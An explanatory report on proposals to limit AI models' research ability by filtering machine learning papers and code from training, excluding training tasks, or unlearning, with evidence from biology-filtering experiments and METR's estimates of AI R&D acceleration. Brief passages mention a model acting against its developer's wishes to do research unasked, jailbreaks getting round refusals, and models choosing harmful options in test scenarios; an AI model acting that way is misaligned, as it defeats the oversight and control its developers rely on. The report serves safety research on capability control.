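# Withholding Machine Learning Research Data and Training Tasks to Limit AI Research Ability

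## What AI research ability is and how a model acquires it

AI research ability is how well an AI model can do the engineering, run the experiments, and choose what to try when developing better AI models. Large language models, which learn from large collections of text and code, now do a growing share of this work at the companies that build them. One proposal is to limit this ability through changes to training. A developer could remove machine learning papers and code from the training text, leave machine learning engineering out of the tasks on which the model practises, or train a finished model further until it loses what it had learned about building AI. Here, "withholding" refers to all three measures.

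No one appears to have published an experiment on withholding machine learning research from a model. Researchers have tried the same techniques on other kinds of knowledge, such as the biology behind dangerous pathogens. The arguments for and against withholding machine learning research therefore rest mostly on analogy with those experiments, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

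### Why anyone would cap it, and how strong it is now

A cap on AI research ability is meant to weaken a feedback loop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that automated research will yield more AI systems and more efficient ones, which then do still more research. Progress could accelerate until people had very little calendar time to notice a problem and respond. A model that was good at most things but poor at AI research would weaken this loop. The danger is mostly in the future. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the developer Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. By November, METR was somewhat more concerned. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated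 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from the company's July models as low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A cap could also hinder work on making AI safe, because much of that work is itself machine learning research, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to do more of it if progress speeds up.

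For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Lorica also notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence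 that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. A doubling is a reasonable central guess, but a much smaller effect remains possible.

### The steps of a research project

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn arithmetic faster if its training problems came in order of difficulty. The project has five steps, some of which are much more like ordinary programming than others.

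| Step | What it involves in this project | Is it ordinary software work? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Judge that ordering the problems is a better use of scarce chips than a dozen rival ideas | No. It takes knowledge of the field, and judgement |
| Write training code | Load and sort the problems, set up the model, save its state at intervals, spread the job over many chips | Mostly. Splitting a model efficiently across chips is a specialism |
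| Run and debug experiments | Restart crashed jobs; find out why a run finished without an error and the model still learned nothing | Partly. Crashes are ordinary; silent failures call for a feel for how training behaves |
| Read results | Decide whether a gain of one percentage point is luck, and whether it would survive in a far larger model | Hardly. The statistics belong to science in general, the guess about scale to machine learning |
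| Decide what to try next | Drop the idea, repeat it at a larger size, or try a different ordering | No |

Researchers who study the removal of knowledge from models distinguish the forget domain, the knowledge or skill that a measure should keep out of a model, from the retain domain, which it should preserve. For withholding, the retain domain is general coding and reasoning. Writing training code belongs to both domains, because a model that can build a bank's payment system can also build most of a training pipeline. Removing research papers would probably not change that.

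Current models are best at the steps that withholding would affect least. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on publicly available models, measures ability by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original plot, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty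 in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do much worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, a small piece of real research, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Everyday research is also messier than a test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

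How much withholding could achieve depends on how much of the speed-up comes from plain coding. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect of coding agents using Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research would not speed up eightfold, since coding is only part of the job. But in every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. If Kwa is roughly right, a model with no special knowledge of machine learning might still speed up a laboratory considerably by writing code under the staff's direction.

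Research needs labour, but it also needs chips for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used this to work backwards from METR's estimate. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while the overall rate of progress doubles, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress, and Cotra reckons they must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If algorithms used to supply a fraction *s* of progress, their pace has to rise by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*, which is 3 when *s* is a half and 2.5 when it is two thirds.

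Finding those algorithms takes both labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally and the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). With *C* fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra widens the speed-up in algorithms to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, which gives 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. These figures depend on the equal weighting, which is an assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will hold research back, but leaves open the possibility that it will do so later.

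The square root weakens the effect of withholding. If a measure cut the labour gain from tenfold to fivefold, discovery in this model would slow by only about 30%. Withholding would have to remove most of what AI contributes to slow discovery substantially.

### What each training stage contributes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty. The model learns about machine learning as a by-product, because it predicts the methods section of a paper better if its weights encode which settings people normally use, and the next line of a training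 script better if they encode what such scripts do. Pretraining thus teaches the model the field's facts and coding conventions, and some of what people have tried.

Developers then train the model on a much smaller body of selected text, such as worked solutions, good answers to questions, or transcripts of an assistant using software tools. The model usually still learns by prediction. This stage adds little knowledge compared with pretraining, but it makes that knowledge much more usable. For example, the model learns to answer a question about a failed training run, when before it might have continued the text with another complaint from the same forum. A developer who filtered only the pretraining text would leave a gap, perhaps a serious one, because worked examples of research are the kind of text that people select for this stage.

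Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model practises in an environment, which is a task with an automatic score. For example, a task might give the model a slow training script and an hour on a single chip, then score it by the accuracy of whatever it trains. The model makes many attempts, and the training program raises the probability of the actions in attempts that scored well and lowers it for the rest. This can teach a model things that no text explains, such as when to abandon a failing run or how to use a small amount of compute.

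Reinforcement learning suits small machine learning experiments well because they produce a numerical result, but it suits the larger choices in research badly. Epoch AI, a research group, studied whether AI progress has sped up and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is too ill-defined, or too slow to confirm, for reinforcement learning to apply easily. That fits the pattern in METR's tests. It also suggests that any ability a model has to choose good research questions comes largely from text or from practice at related tasks, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

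Each of the three measures applies at a different point in this sequence. Data filtering removes forget-domain text before the model learns from it, mainly in pretraining. Excluding tasks changes what the model practises during reinforcement learning. Unlearning is further training of a model that already has the knowledge; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes work of this kind on biological threats and on the generation of nude images. A developer who filters must decide what to remove before paying for the training run, and can correct a mistake only by training again. With unlearning, the developer can experiment on a finished model, but someone must guard or delete the unrestricted original.

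### Lacking an ability and declining to use it

A model may fail to help with AI research because it lacks the ability, or because its developer has trained it to refuse. Shah and colleagues treat these as separate safeguards. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it has to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals. Capability suppression would remove the ability. They would prefer suppression in principle, but wrote in 2025 that it had proved technically hard to achieve and might damage too many legitimate uses.

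The two safeguards support different arguments for safety. If a model lacks an ability, its developer can rely on low scores on tests of that ability. If the model has the ability but declines to use it, the developer must show that the refusals and other barriers withstand determined attempts to break them. The difference is larger than usual for AI research because the most important user is the developer. A company can train its public model to refuse and keep a copy for its own staff that does not, in which case refusal does not limit the feedback loop. Refusal also offers little protection against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since such a model could do the research without being asked.

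A low score can mean that a model never learned the skill, that it refuses to use it, or that unlearning has hidden the skill without erasing it. One way to tell whether the skill is absent or only hidden is to train the model briefly on the missing material and see how quickly its score rises.

The same idea yields a demanding standard for a removed ability: restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. One can write the standard as a ratio:

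*r* = (cost of restoring the ability in the treated model) ÷ (cost of creating it in a comparable model that never had it)

Suppose that teaching a comparable model to debug training runs takes 10,000 chip-hours. If the treated model recovers the skill after 100 chip-hours, *r* is 0.01, and most of the ability was still in the weights. If it needs 9,000, *r* is 0.9, and the removal was nearly complete. The basic limits of unlearning described in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) include the difficulty of verifying that it worked and of making it withstand relearning.

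The ratio doesn't show whether a filtered model would be easy to retrain. A model that never saw any machine learning text is itself the comparable model, so a perfect filter scores 1 by definition, even if the model could learn the withheld ability in few chip-hours. A model that already programs well and knows statistics might need only a modest set of papers and exercises to become a competent machine learning engineer, and both the top and the bottom of the fraction would then be low. Evaluating a filter therefore also requires measuring how much data or computing power it takes to bring the withheld ability up to the level of an unrestricted model. Whether that amount is high depends on who is retraining the model. Ten thousand chip-hours might deter a hobbyist who has downloaded a model's weights, but would be negligible for a company that trains such models commercially.

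Measuring either quantity requires a score for the ability, and engineering is the easiest part to score. An experimenter can count the chip-hours it takes for a treated model to write a working training script again. There is no equally good measure of skill at choosing what to try, which is the part of AI research ability that withholding is most likely to affect without also damaging general coding.

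## What would count as machine learning research material

All three forms of withholding need a forget domain, and "AI research ability" is too vague to be one. A developer has to decide which documents to filter out, which tasks to exclude, or which examples to use for unlearning. Much of the borderline material is also useful to programmers, statisticians and biologists, so the choice affects how much ordinary ability the model loses as well as how much research ability.

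### Three definitions

A narrow definition covers material on how to train frontier language models, the most capable general models of their time. It includes papers on how performance changes with model size, code that spreads one model over thousands of chips, methods for reinforcement learning on language models, and accounts of why large training runs fail. Few people outside AI laboratories need this material, so removing it should affect few other users. However, a narrow filter would keep a tutorial on training a tiny language model on a laptop. Such a tutorial explains the training loop, how to choose the step size, and how to tell whether the model is merely memorising its data, all of which also applies to frontier models.

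A middle definition covers all machine learning research: papers that propose or test methods, textbooks and courses, and the software that researchers use, whether the models process language, classify images or control robot arms. Universities and conferences already use roughly this boundary, which makes it easier to apply. A developer using this definition would withhold the laptop tutorial.

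A broad definition adds the fields beneath machine learning. These are statistics, optimisation (methods for finding the values that make some quantity as small as possible), and the programming of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. The case for going this far is that a model could use these fields to work out a good deal of machine learning for itself. Take the problem of training a model *f* with weights *w* on *n* examples, where *x*ᵢ is an input and *y*ᵢ the right answer:

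choose *w* to minimise (1/*n*) × Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ, *w*), *y*ᵢ)

If *f* is a straight line and the loss is the squared error, this is the least-squares fit from an introductory statistics course. If *f* is a neural network and the loss penalizes poor next-token predictions, this is pretraining. A model that has learned line-fitting has also learned the general form of the problem, but not the many practical discoveries that make the method work for large networks. The drawback of the broad definition is that it also covers statistics and numerical methods that banks, hospitals and weather services rely on, which belong to the retain domain.

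### Six hard examples

| Material | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra textbook | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Source code of PyTorch | Disputable | Remove | Remove |
| GPU kernel for graphics | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Biology paper that trains a neural network | Keep | Disputable | Remove |
| Interpretability paper | Disputable | Remove | Remove |
| News story about chatbots | Keep | Keep | Keep |

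Removing textbooks on linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, would hurt the retain domain far more than the forget domain. A layer of a neural network is mostly a matrix multiplication, but these textbooks don't explain which networks to build or how to train them, and physicists and game programmers need the subject as much as AI researchers do.

The graphics kernel is harder to classify. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip originally designed for drawing images that is now the most common kind of accelerator, and a kernel is a small program that it runs on many pieces of data at once. For example, a kernel can blur a photograph by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A convolutional network, a standard design for recognising images, performs the same operation with weights that it learns. Programmers speed up both in much the same ways,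 such as by loading each block of pixels into fast memory once and reusing it. A model that can write an excellent blur kernel can therefore write some of the low-level code for training, and it would keep that skill if developers withheld only the material covered by the narrow or middle definition.

PyTorch is a free software library for building and training neural networks. The middle definition clearly covers it, since it contains the code that calculates how each weight should change. The narrow definition would probably remove only the parts that spread training over many machines, since hospitals and hobbyists also use the rest. Removing the library's source code would achieve little if the public programs that call it stayed in the corpus. Some of those programs are data-analysis scripts in which three lines out of a thousand use PyTorch, so a rule about whole documents has to set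 a limit on how much machine learning a file may contain. A filter that acts on individual tokens partly avoids this problem.

Whether the biology paper counts depends on whether "machine learning research" means research on machine learning or research that uses it. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques and found 4.9 million that named at least one. Computer science and engineering account for 51% of them. The other 2.4 million or so come from medicine, environmental science and many other fields, and most of them apply the techniques without developing them. A model would learn very little from one such paper, but together their methods sections repeatedly describe standard practice, such as how to split data for training and testing, what step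 size to use and when to stop training. The study's own criterion is close to the broad definition, and it shows how quickly a loose definition expands. It counts linear and logistic regression as machine learning, so a medical paper qualifies if its abstract mentions a logistic regression.

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained model. It is machine learning research by any ordinary standard, so a developer using the middle definition would withhold it, along with most other technical work on AI safety. A developer who wanted AI to help with safety research might make an exception, but that would let in material that is also useful for other machine learning research. For example, a paper on how networks store facts may also help someone design a better network.

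A news story about chatbots contains almost nothing that would help anyone build one, and it is not withheld under any of the three definitions. Only crude filters, such as keyword matching, would have trouble with it. They could remove the story because it is full of words like "AI" and the names of laboratories, and miss a training script that contains neither.

### How much text a filter would remove

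Suppose a developer uses the middle definition to filter a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 1% of which is machine learning text. The filter catches 95% of that text and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. All these numbers are assumptions.

The corpus holds 100 billion relevant tokens and 9,900 billion irrelevant ones. The filter removes 95 billion relevant tokens and 99 billion irrelevant ones, so just over half of the text it removes is irrelevant, even though it removes only 1% of all the irrelevant text. The 5 billion relevant tokens it leaves are equivalent to half a million research papers of 10,000 tokens each.

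More generally, let *p* be the relevant share of the corpus, *R* the fraction of relevant text that the filter catches, and *f* the fraction of irrelevant text that it wrongly flags. The proportion of the removed text that is relevant is then

*pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator dominates and most of the removed text is irrelevant. No one appears to have published a measured share for machine learning alone. The nearest figure is from *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset that the company Essential AI built from a crawl of the public web. Essential AI used a language model to label 104.6 million pages by subject, and the model labeled 7.5% of them as computer science or software engineering. Méndez Isla and colleagues found that 15% of computer science papers name a machine learning technique. If the same proportion held for web pages about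 computing, machine learning would make up about 1.1% of the web. That estimate is probably too high for general web text, because many pages about computing are programming help and product documentation. A corpus to which the developer has added research papers and code could have a larger share.

The next table repeats the calculation for different shares, in billions of tokens. The bottom row treats all of computing as relevant.

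| Relevant share | Relevant text removed | Irrelevant text removed | Relevant text left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 5 |
| 7.5% | 712.5 | 92.5 | 37.5 |

The filter looks most precise in the bottom row, but only because the definition has swallowed ordinary programming, which the developer wanted to keep.

A filter's mistakes will probably cluster in text that resembles machine learning material, such as statistics, numerical code and bioinformatics, so even a 1% error rate could remove much of the text in a small neighbouring field. Mathematics, for example, makes up only about 0.5% of the pages in the Essential AI sample. If pages on all subjects were equally long, that would be roughly 50 billion tokens in the imaginary corpus, about half the number wrongly flagged (99 billion).

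A good filter can beat the assumed 95% and 1%, at least for mathematics on sites that are plainly about it. Essential AI built its filters to collect text, but a developer could use the same filters to remove it. One simple mathematics classifier found 98.5% of the pages on a set of hand-picked mathematical sites, but it flagged 47.9% of the whole crawl. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 3.8% of the crawl but found only 74.6% of those pages. Selecting by the language model's subject labels found 98.0% of them and flagged 0.5% of the crawl.

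Fine subject categories are harder to label consistently than broad ones. Essential AI compared its labelling model with two reference models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.88 for broad subjects such as science, 0.81 at the level of mathematics and 0.64 at the level of algebra. The labellers were models from 2024, and newer ones may well agree more often, but "how to train frontier language models" is a finer category than algebra, which counts against the narrow definition.

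Relevant text also turns up in unlikely places. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) traced the words of songs and books through training corpora. In one corpus, text matching "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents. On the web, the lyrics turned up in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a sandwich review, among other places. A filter with a 95% chance of catching each of 147 documents would miss about seven.

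Jha and colleagues then tried to choose text for unlearning by searching a corpus for passages that matched the target works. With one search method and one unlearning algorithm, six models could reproduce an average of 21% fewer passages from the works meant to be suppressed and 23% fewer from works meant to be preserved. Using the target passages directly made suppression nearly complete, but it still spread to other works, and some models lost general ability. Reciting lyrics is much narrower than a research skill, so the analogy is loose. If anything, know-how about training models should be harder to identify in a corpus, because people can explain it in many different words.

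### A filter for talk about AI

At least one team has removed text about AI from an entire pretraining corpus, though for a different purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about AI that misbehaves. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of "midtraining", a later stage with longer and higher-quality documents. For one model, they first filtered both datasets with a list of keywords.

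Some terms were enough by themselves to flag a document, including the names of laboratories such as OpenAI, the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "transformer", the network design behind most language models. The filter also flagged any document that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team wanted the list to catch all of 230 sample documents about hostile AI and similar non-human beings while removing less than 10% of the training data, and accepted that it would also flag many documents wrongly.

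The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. If about 1% of such data is machine learning text, at most about one in nine flagged tokens can have been relevant to research. For example, one flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on making business contacts. Keywords can also have different meanings in different fields. Méndez Isla and colleagues had to drop "GPT" when searching pharmacology papers, where it is the name of a liver enzyme, and "neural network" when searching neuroscience papers, where it may refer to neurons in a brain.

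The filter must have removed some research, because terms like "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most frequent triggers. Tice and colleagues checked the keyword list against stories and essays about AI but did not report how well it caught research papers or training code, so nobody knows how much research it missed. Code that defines and trains a network might not contain any of the listed words. Tice and colleagues think a keyword list is probably unsuitable for commercial training runs and suggest classifiers or multi-stage filters instead.

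After the same later training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks, and the unfiltered model averaged 0.49. Their scores for general knowledge and school arithmetic were identical, and about half of the small drop came from a single test of how well a model handles the letters within words. Replacing 9% of the web text with repeats of other documents therefore did little visible harm, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to filter broadly. But none of the seven tests involved writing code, the models were far smaller than frontier ones, and the team could afford to train each version only once. The later training also used the same conversations for both models, including some on science and technology, which may have restored some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

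Filtering changed how the models behaved. Before the later training, the filtered model chose the harmful option in 31% of one set of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI to the unfiltered data lowered the rate from 45% to 9%. A developer who removes safety papers along with other machine learning research should therefore expect some effect on the model's behavior, with the direction depending on whether the removed text mostly described AI behaving badly or well.

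### Which mistakes to prefer

People who want to slow AI development by rationing computing power face a similar problem of definition. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a standard way to decide which uses of a company's compute make AI more capable, so that a law or a voluntary commitment could restrict them. They set three requirements: restricting these activities must slow AI progress substantially, it must still do so if companies reframe their work to escape the definition, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to apply the definition. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but they propose a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety.

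These requirements are also useful for withholding. A company could easily evade the narrow definition, for example by keeping a course on training medium-sized models and calling it data science. The broad definition is harder to evade but would do too much damage to be attractive. The middle one seems the best starting point, though it leaves a model with much of the mathematics and programming from which it could relearn the rest.

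Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. This preference for false positives is easier to accept for compute than for training text. A company whose harmless project is misclassified can still run it within a tighter compute budget. If a filter wrongly removes useful text, the model may never learn what it contains. Suppose that a more aggressive filter in the worked example catches 99% of relevant text, up from 95% with the original filter, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, up from 1%. It would remove another 4 billion relevant tokens and another 396 billion irrelevant ones, or 99 extra irrelevant tokens for every extra relevant one.

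Whether that trade is good depends on what the 396 billion tokens contain. News about chatbots is plentiful, and a model learns little from it that it could not learn elsewhere, so a developer could discard all of it. Text on numerical methods or GPU programming is scarcer and probably improves general coding ability more, so it makes sense to tolerate more misses there.

Even people who broadly agree about slowing AI down disagree about whether safety research should count. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield exempt "narrow safety activities", but suggest dropping the exemption if it makes the definition too hard to apply. An interpretability paper with some use in building better models would be withheld under the first rule but might not be under the second.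 Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to write, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot gain much capability from the compute it reports as exempt.

Tolerating imprecise boundaries works less well for text. Westover and Sheffield can ignore activities that use very little compute because they aim to limit the total. A document's size is a much poorer guide to its importance. A good textbook on training language models might run to 300,000 tokens, which is 0.000003% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, but a developer who included it among the carefully selected documents of a later training stage could teach a model a great deal with it.

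## Filtering machine learning papers and code from pretraining

The most direct way to withhold machine learning research material is to delete it from the training data before pretraining. Developers of biological models already filter their data this way. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the team behind Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants). The team behind ESM3-open, a model of proteins, excluded a large set of viral proteins. No published experiment has tested filtering machine learning material, so the best evidence on language models comes from filtering weapons-related biology and medicine.

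### How a filter works

Filtering starts with labelled examples of text to remove and text to keep. Experts can supply the labels, or a strong language model can assign them by following written instructions. For machine learning, the first group might contain conference papers and training scripts, and the second might contain statistics lectures and code for web servers. The second group needs many examples like these that are closely related to machine learning, because a classifier trained only on machine learning papers and cookery blogs may learn to recognise technical writing in general.

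The developer then trains a classifier on the examples. The classifier has to be small, because it will read trillions of tokens, and running a frontier model over that much text would take too much compute. One solution is to check every document against a list of keywords and send only the suspicious ones to the classifier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Deep Ignorance* to remove text related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject and kept 6,178 of the terms. More than 90% of the documents in their corpus contained fewer than two of these terms, so they were kept without being sent to the classifier. Even when both stages were applied to the whole corpus, building and running the filter took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

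The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches more of the forget domain but also more text outside it. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so a document with even a slight resemblance to the target was removed. This removed about 5% of the documents in the last stage of pretraining, whereas a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

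A developer can delete whole documents or act on single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two ways of doing the latter. The first is masking, which changes the penalty that the model learns from. Write *x*ₜ for the token at position *t*, and set *m*ₜ to 0 if the classifier flags that token and to 1 if it does not. The penalty for a document is then

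−Σ *m*ₜ × log *p*(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens)

The first method leaves flagged tokens out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them, but they remain in the input as context for later tokens. The second method, removal, also replaces each flagged token with a blank marker, so the token never enters the model's input. In a data-analysis script with three lines of PyTorch and a thousand other lines, either method could withhold the PyTorch and keep the rest.

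The developer also has to replace the removed text. Otherwise the filtered model trains on less data, and a lower score could come from either the missing subject or the shorter training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic solved this by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger pool (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents twice, and in one version replaced the removed text with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

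Then the developer trains a model from scratch. The filter should run from the beginning: when Rathi and Radford switched it on only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective. The later training stages need filtering too. For an experiment, the developer also trains an unfiltered twin and tests both models on the forget and retain domains. Raw scores on multiple-choice tests can mislead, because guessing among four options scores 25%. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how much of the performance above chance survives:

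share kept = (filtered score − chance) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

### How much knowledge a filter removes

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, once on the full corpus and several times on filtered versions. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on virology, genetic engineering and related subjects, used as a harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Their strict filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the last. In the last stage, the lenient filter also used the classifier to keep some documents that the keyword list had flagged, so it removed only 5.0%.

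| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown together | Biothreat questions, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Lenient filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The second format measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The model scored at chance in this format with the strict filter. When the prompt showed all four options, the model retained 58% of its above-chance performance with the strict filter and 50% with the lenient filter.

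The gap between the formats may reflect the models' ability to guess answers from clues in the choices. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues discarded 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the choices alone, but some clues probably remain. If so, the scores in the first column overstate the filtered models' knowledge.

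General ability barely changed. The lenient filter raised the average score, mostly because of a jump on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That jump probably has more to do with luck or the replacement text than with biology. None of the general tests involved writing programs.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller effect. They filtered out pretraining data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the score on harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's performance above chance. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, which left little room for filtering to lower the score, so the result is a poor guide to how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise score well.

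They found no significant loss on MMLU, on chemistry and biology questions, or in how well the model predicted prose and code. The results for mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others. The finding on code is weak evidence that machine learning data could be withheld without harming coding ability, because text about nerve agents has very little to do with programming and there was no particular reason for its removal to affect code.

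Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers applies better to machine learning. They tested six on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed documents and false alarms. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they combined it with a small classifier trained on labelled examples in a two-step filter. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than the unfiltered one. The small classifier alone worked better than the two-step filter. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer filtering for machine learning could run into the same problem, and would find out only after paying to train a model.

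Filtering does not always work even in biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these results with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for which filtering appeared ineffective. The details of the filters may explain the difference, but developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

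Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology. They found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical text in many of the documents it keeps.

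A model can learn a good deal from scattered passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A model could pick up machine learning the same way, because blog posts, forum answers and company documentation contain many short explanations and snippets of training code.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used an existing language model. They identified 600 features in its internal activity that respond to medical content, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the labels to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content, so that the whole of a phrase like "insert the catheter" would count as medical. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like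 "virus" can be a term from medicine or from computer security.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. Another language model judged the filtered models' answers to ordinary health questions to be at least ten times less correct. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

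Their most striking number is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model. Let *C*₁ be the compute used to train the filtered model, and *C*₂ the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂

After token removal, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Developers usually increase a model's size and its training text in the same proportion, so compute grows with the square of size. The unfiltered model equivalent to the token-removal model would then be about √7,000, or 84, times smaller, with about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the paper's range, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line.

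Teaching the filtered model medicine could take far less compute than the 7,000-fold slowdown suggests. The slowdown is also large partly because extra compute improves prediction slowly. Suppose that a model's loss, the average penalty per token, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an assumed value). A 7,000-fold slowdown then means a loss 7,000^0.05, or about 1.6, times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown means a loss about 1.2 times as high.

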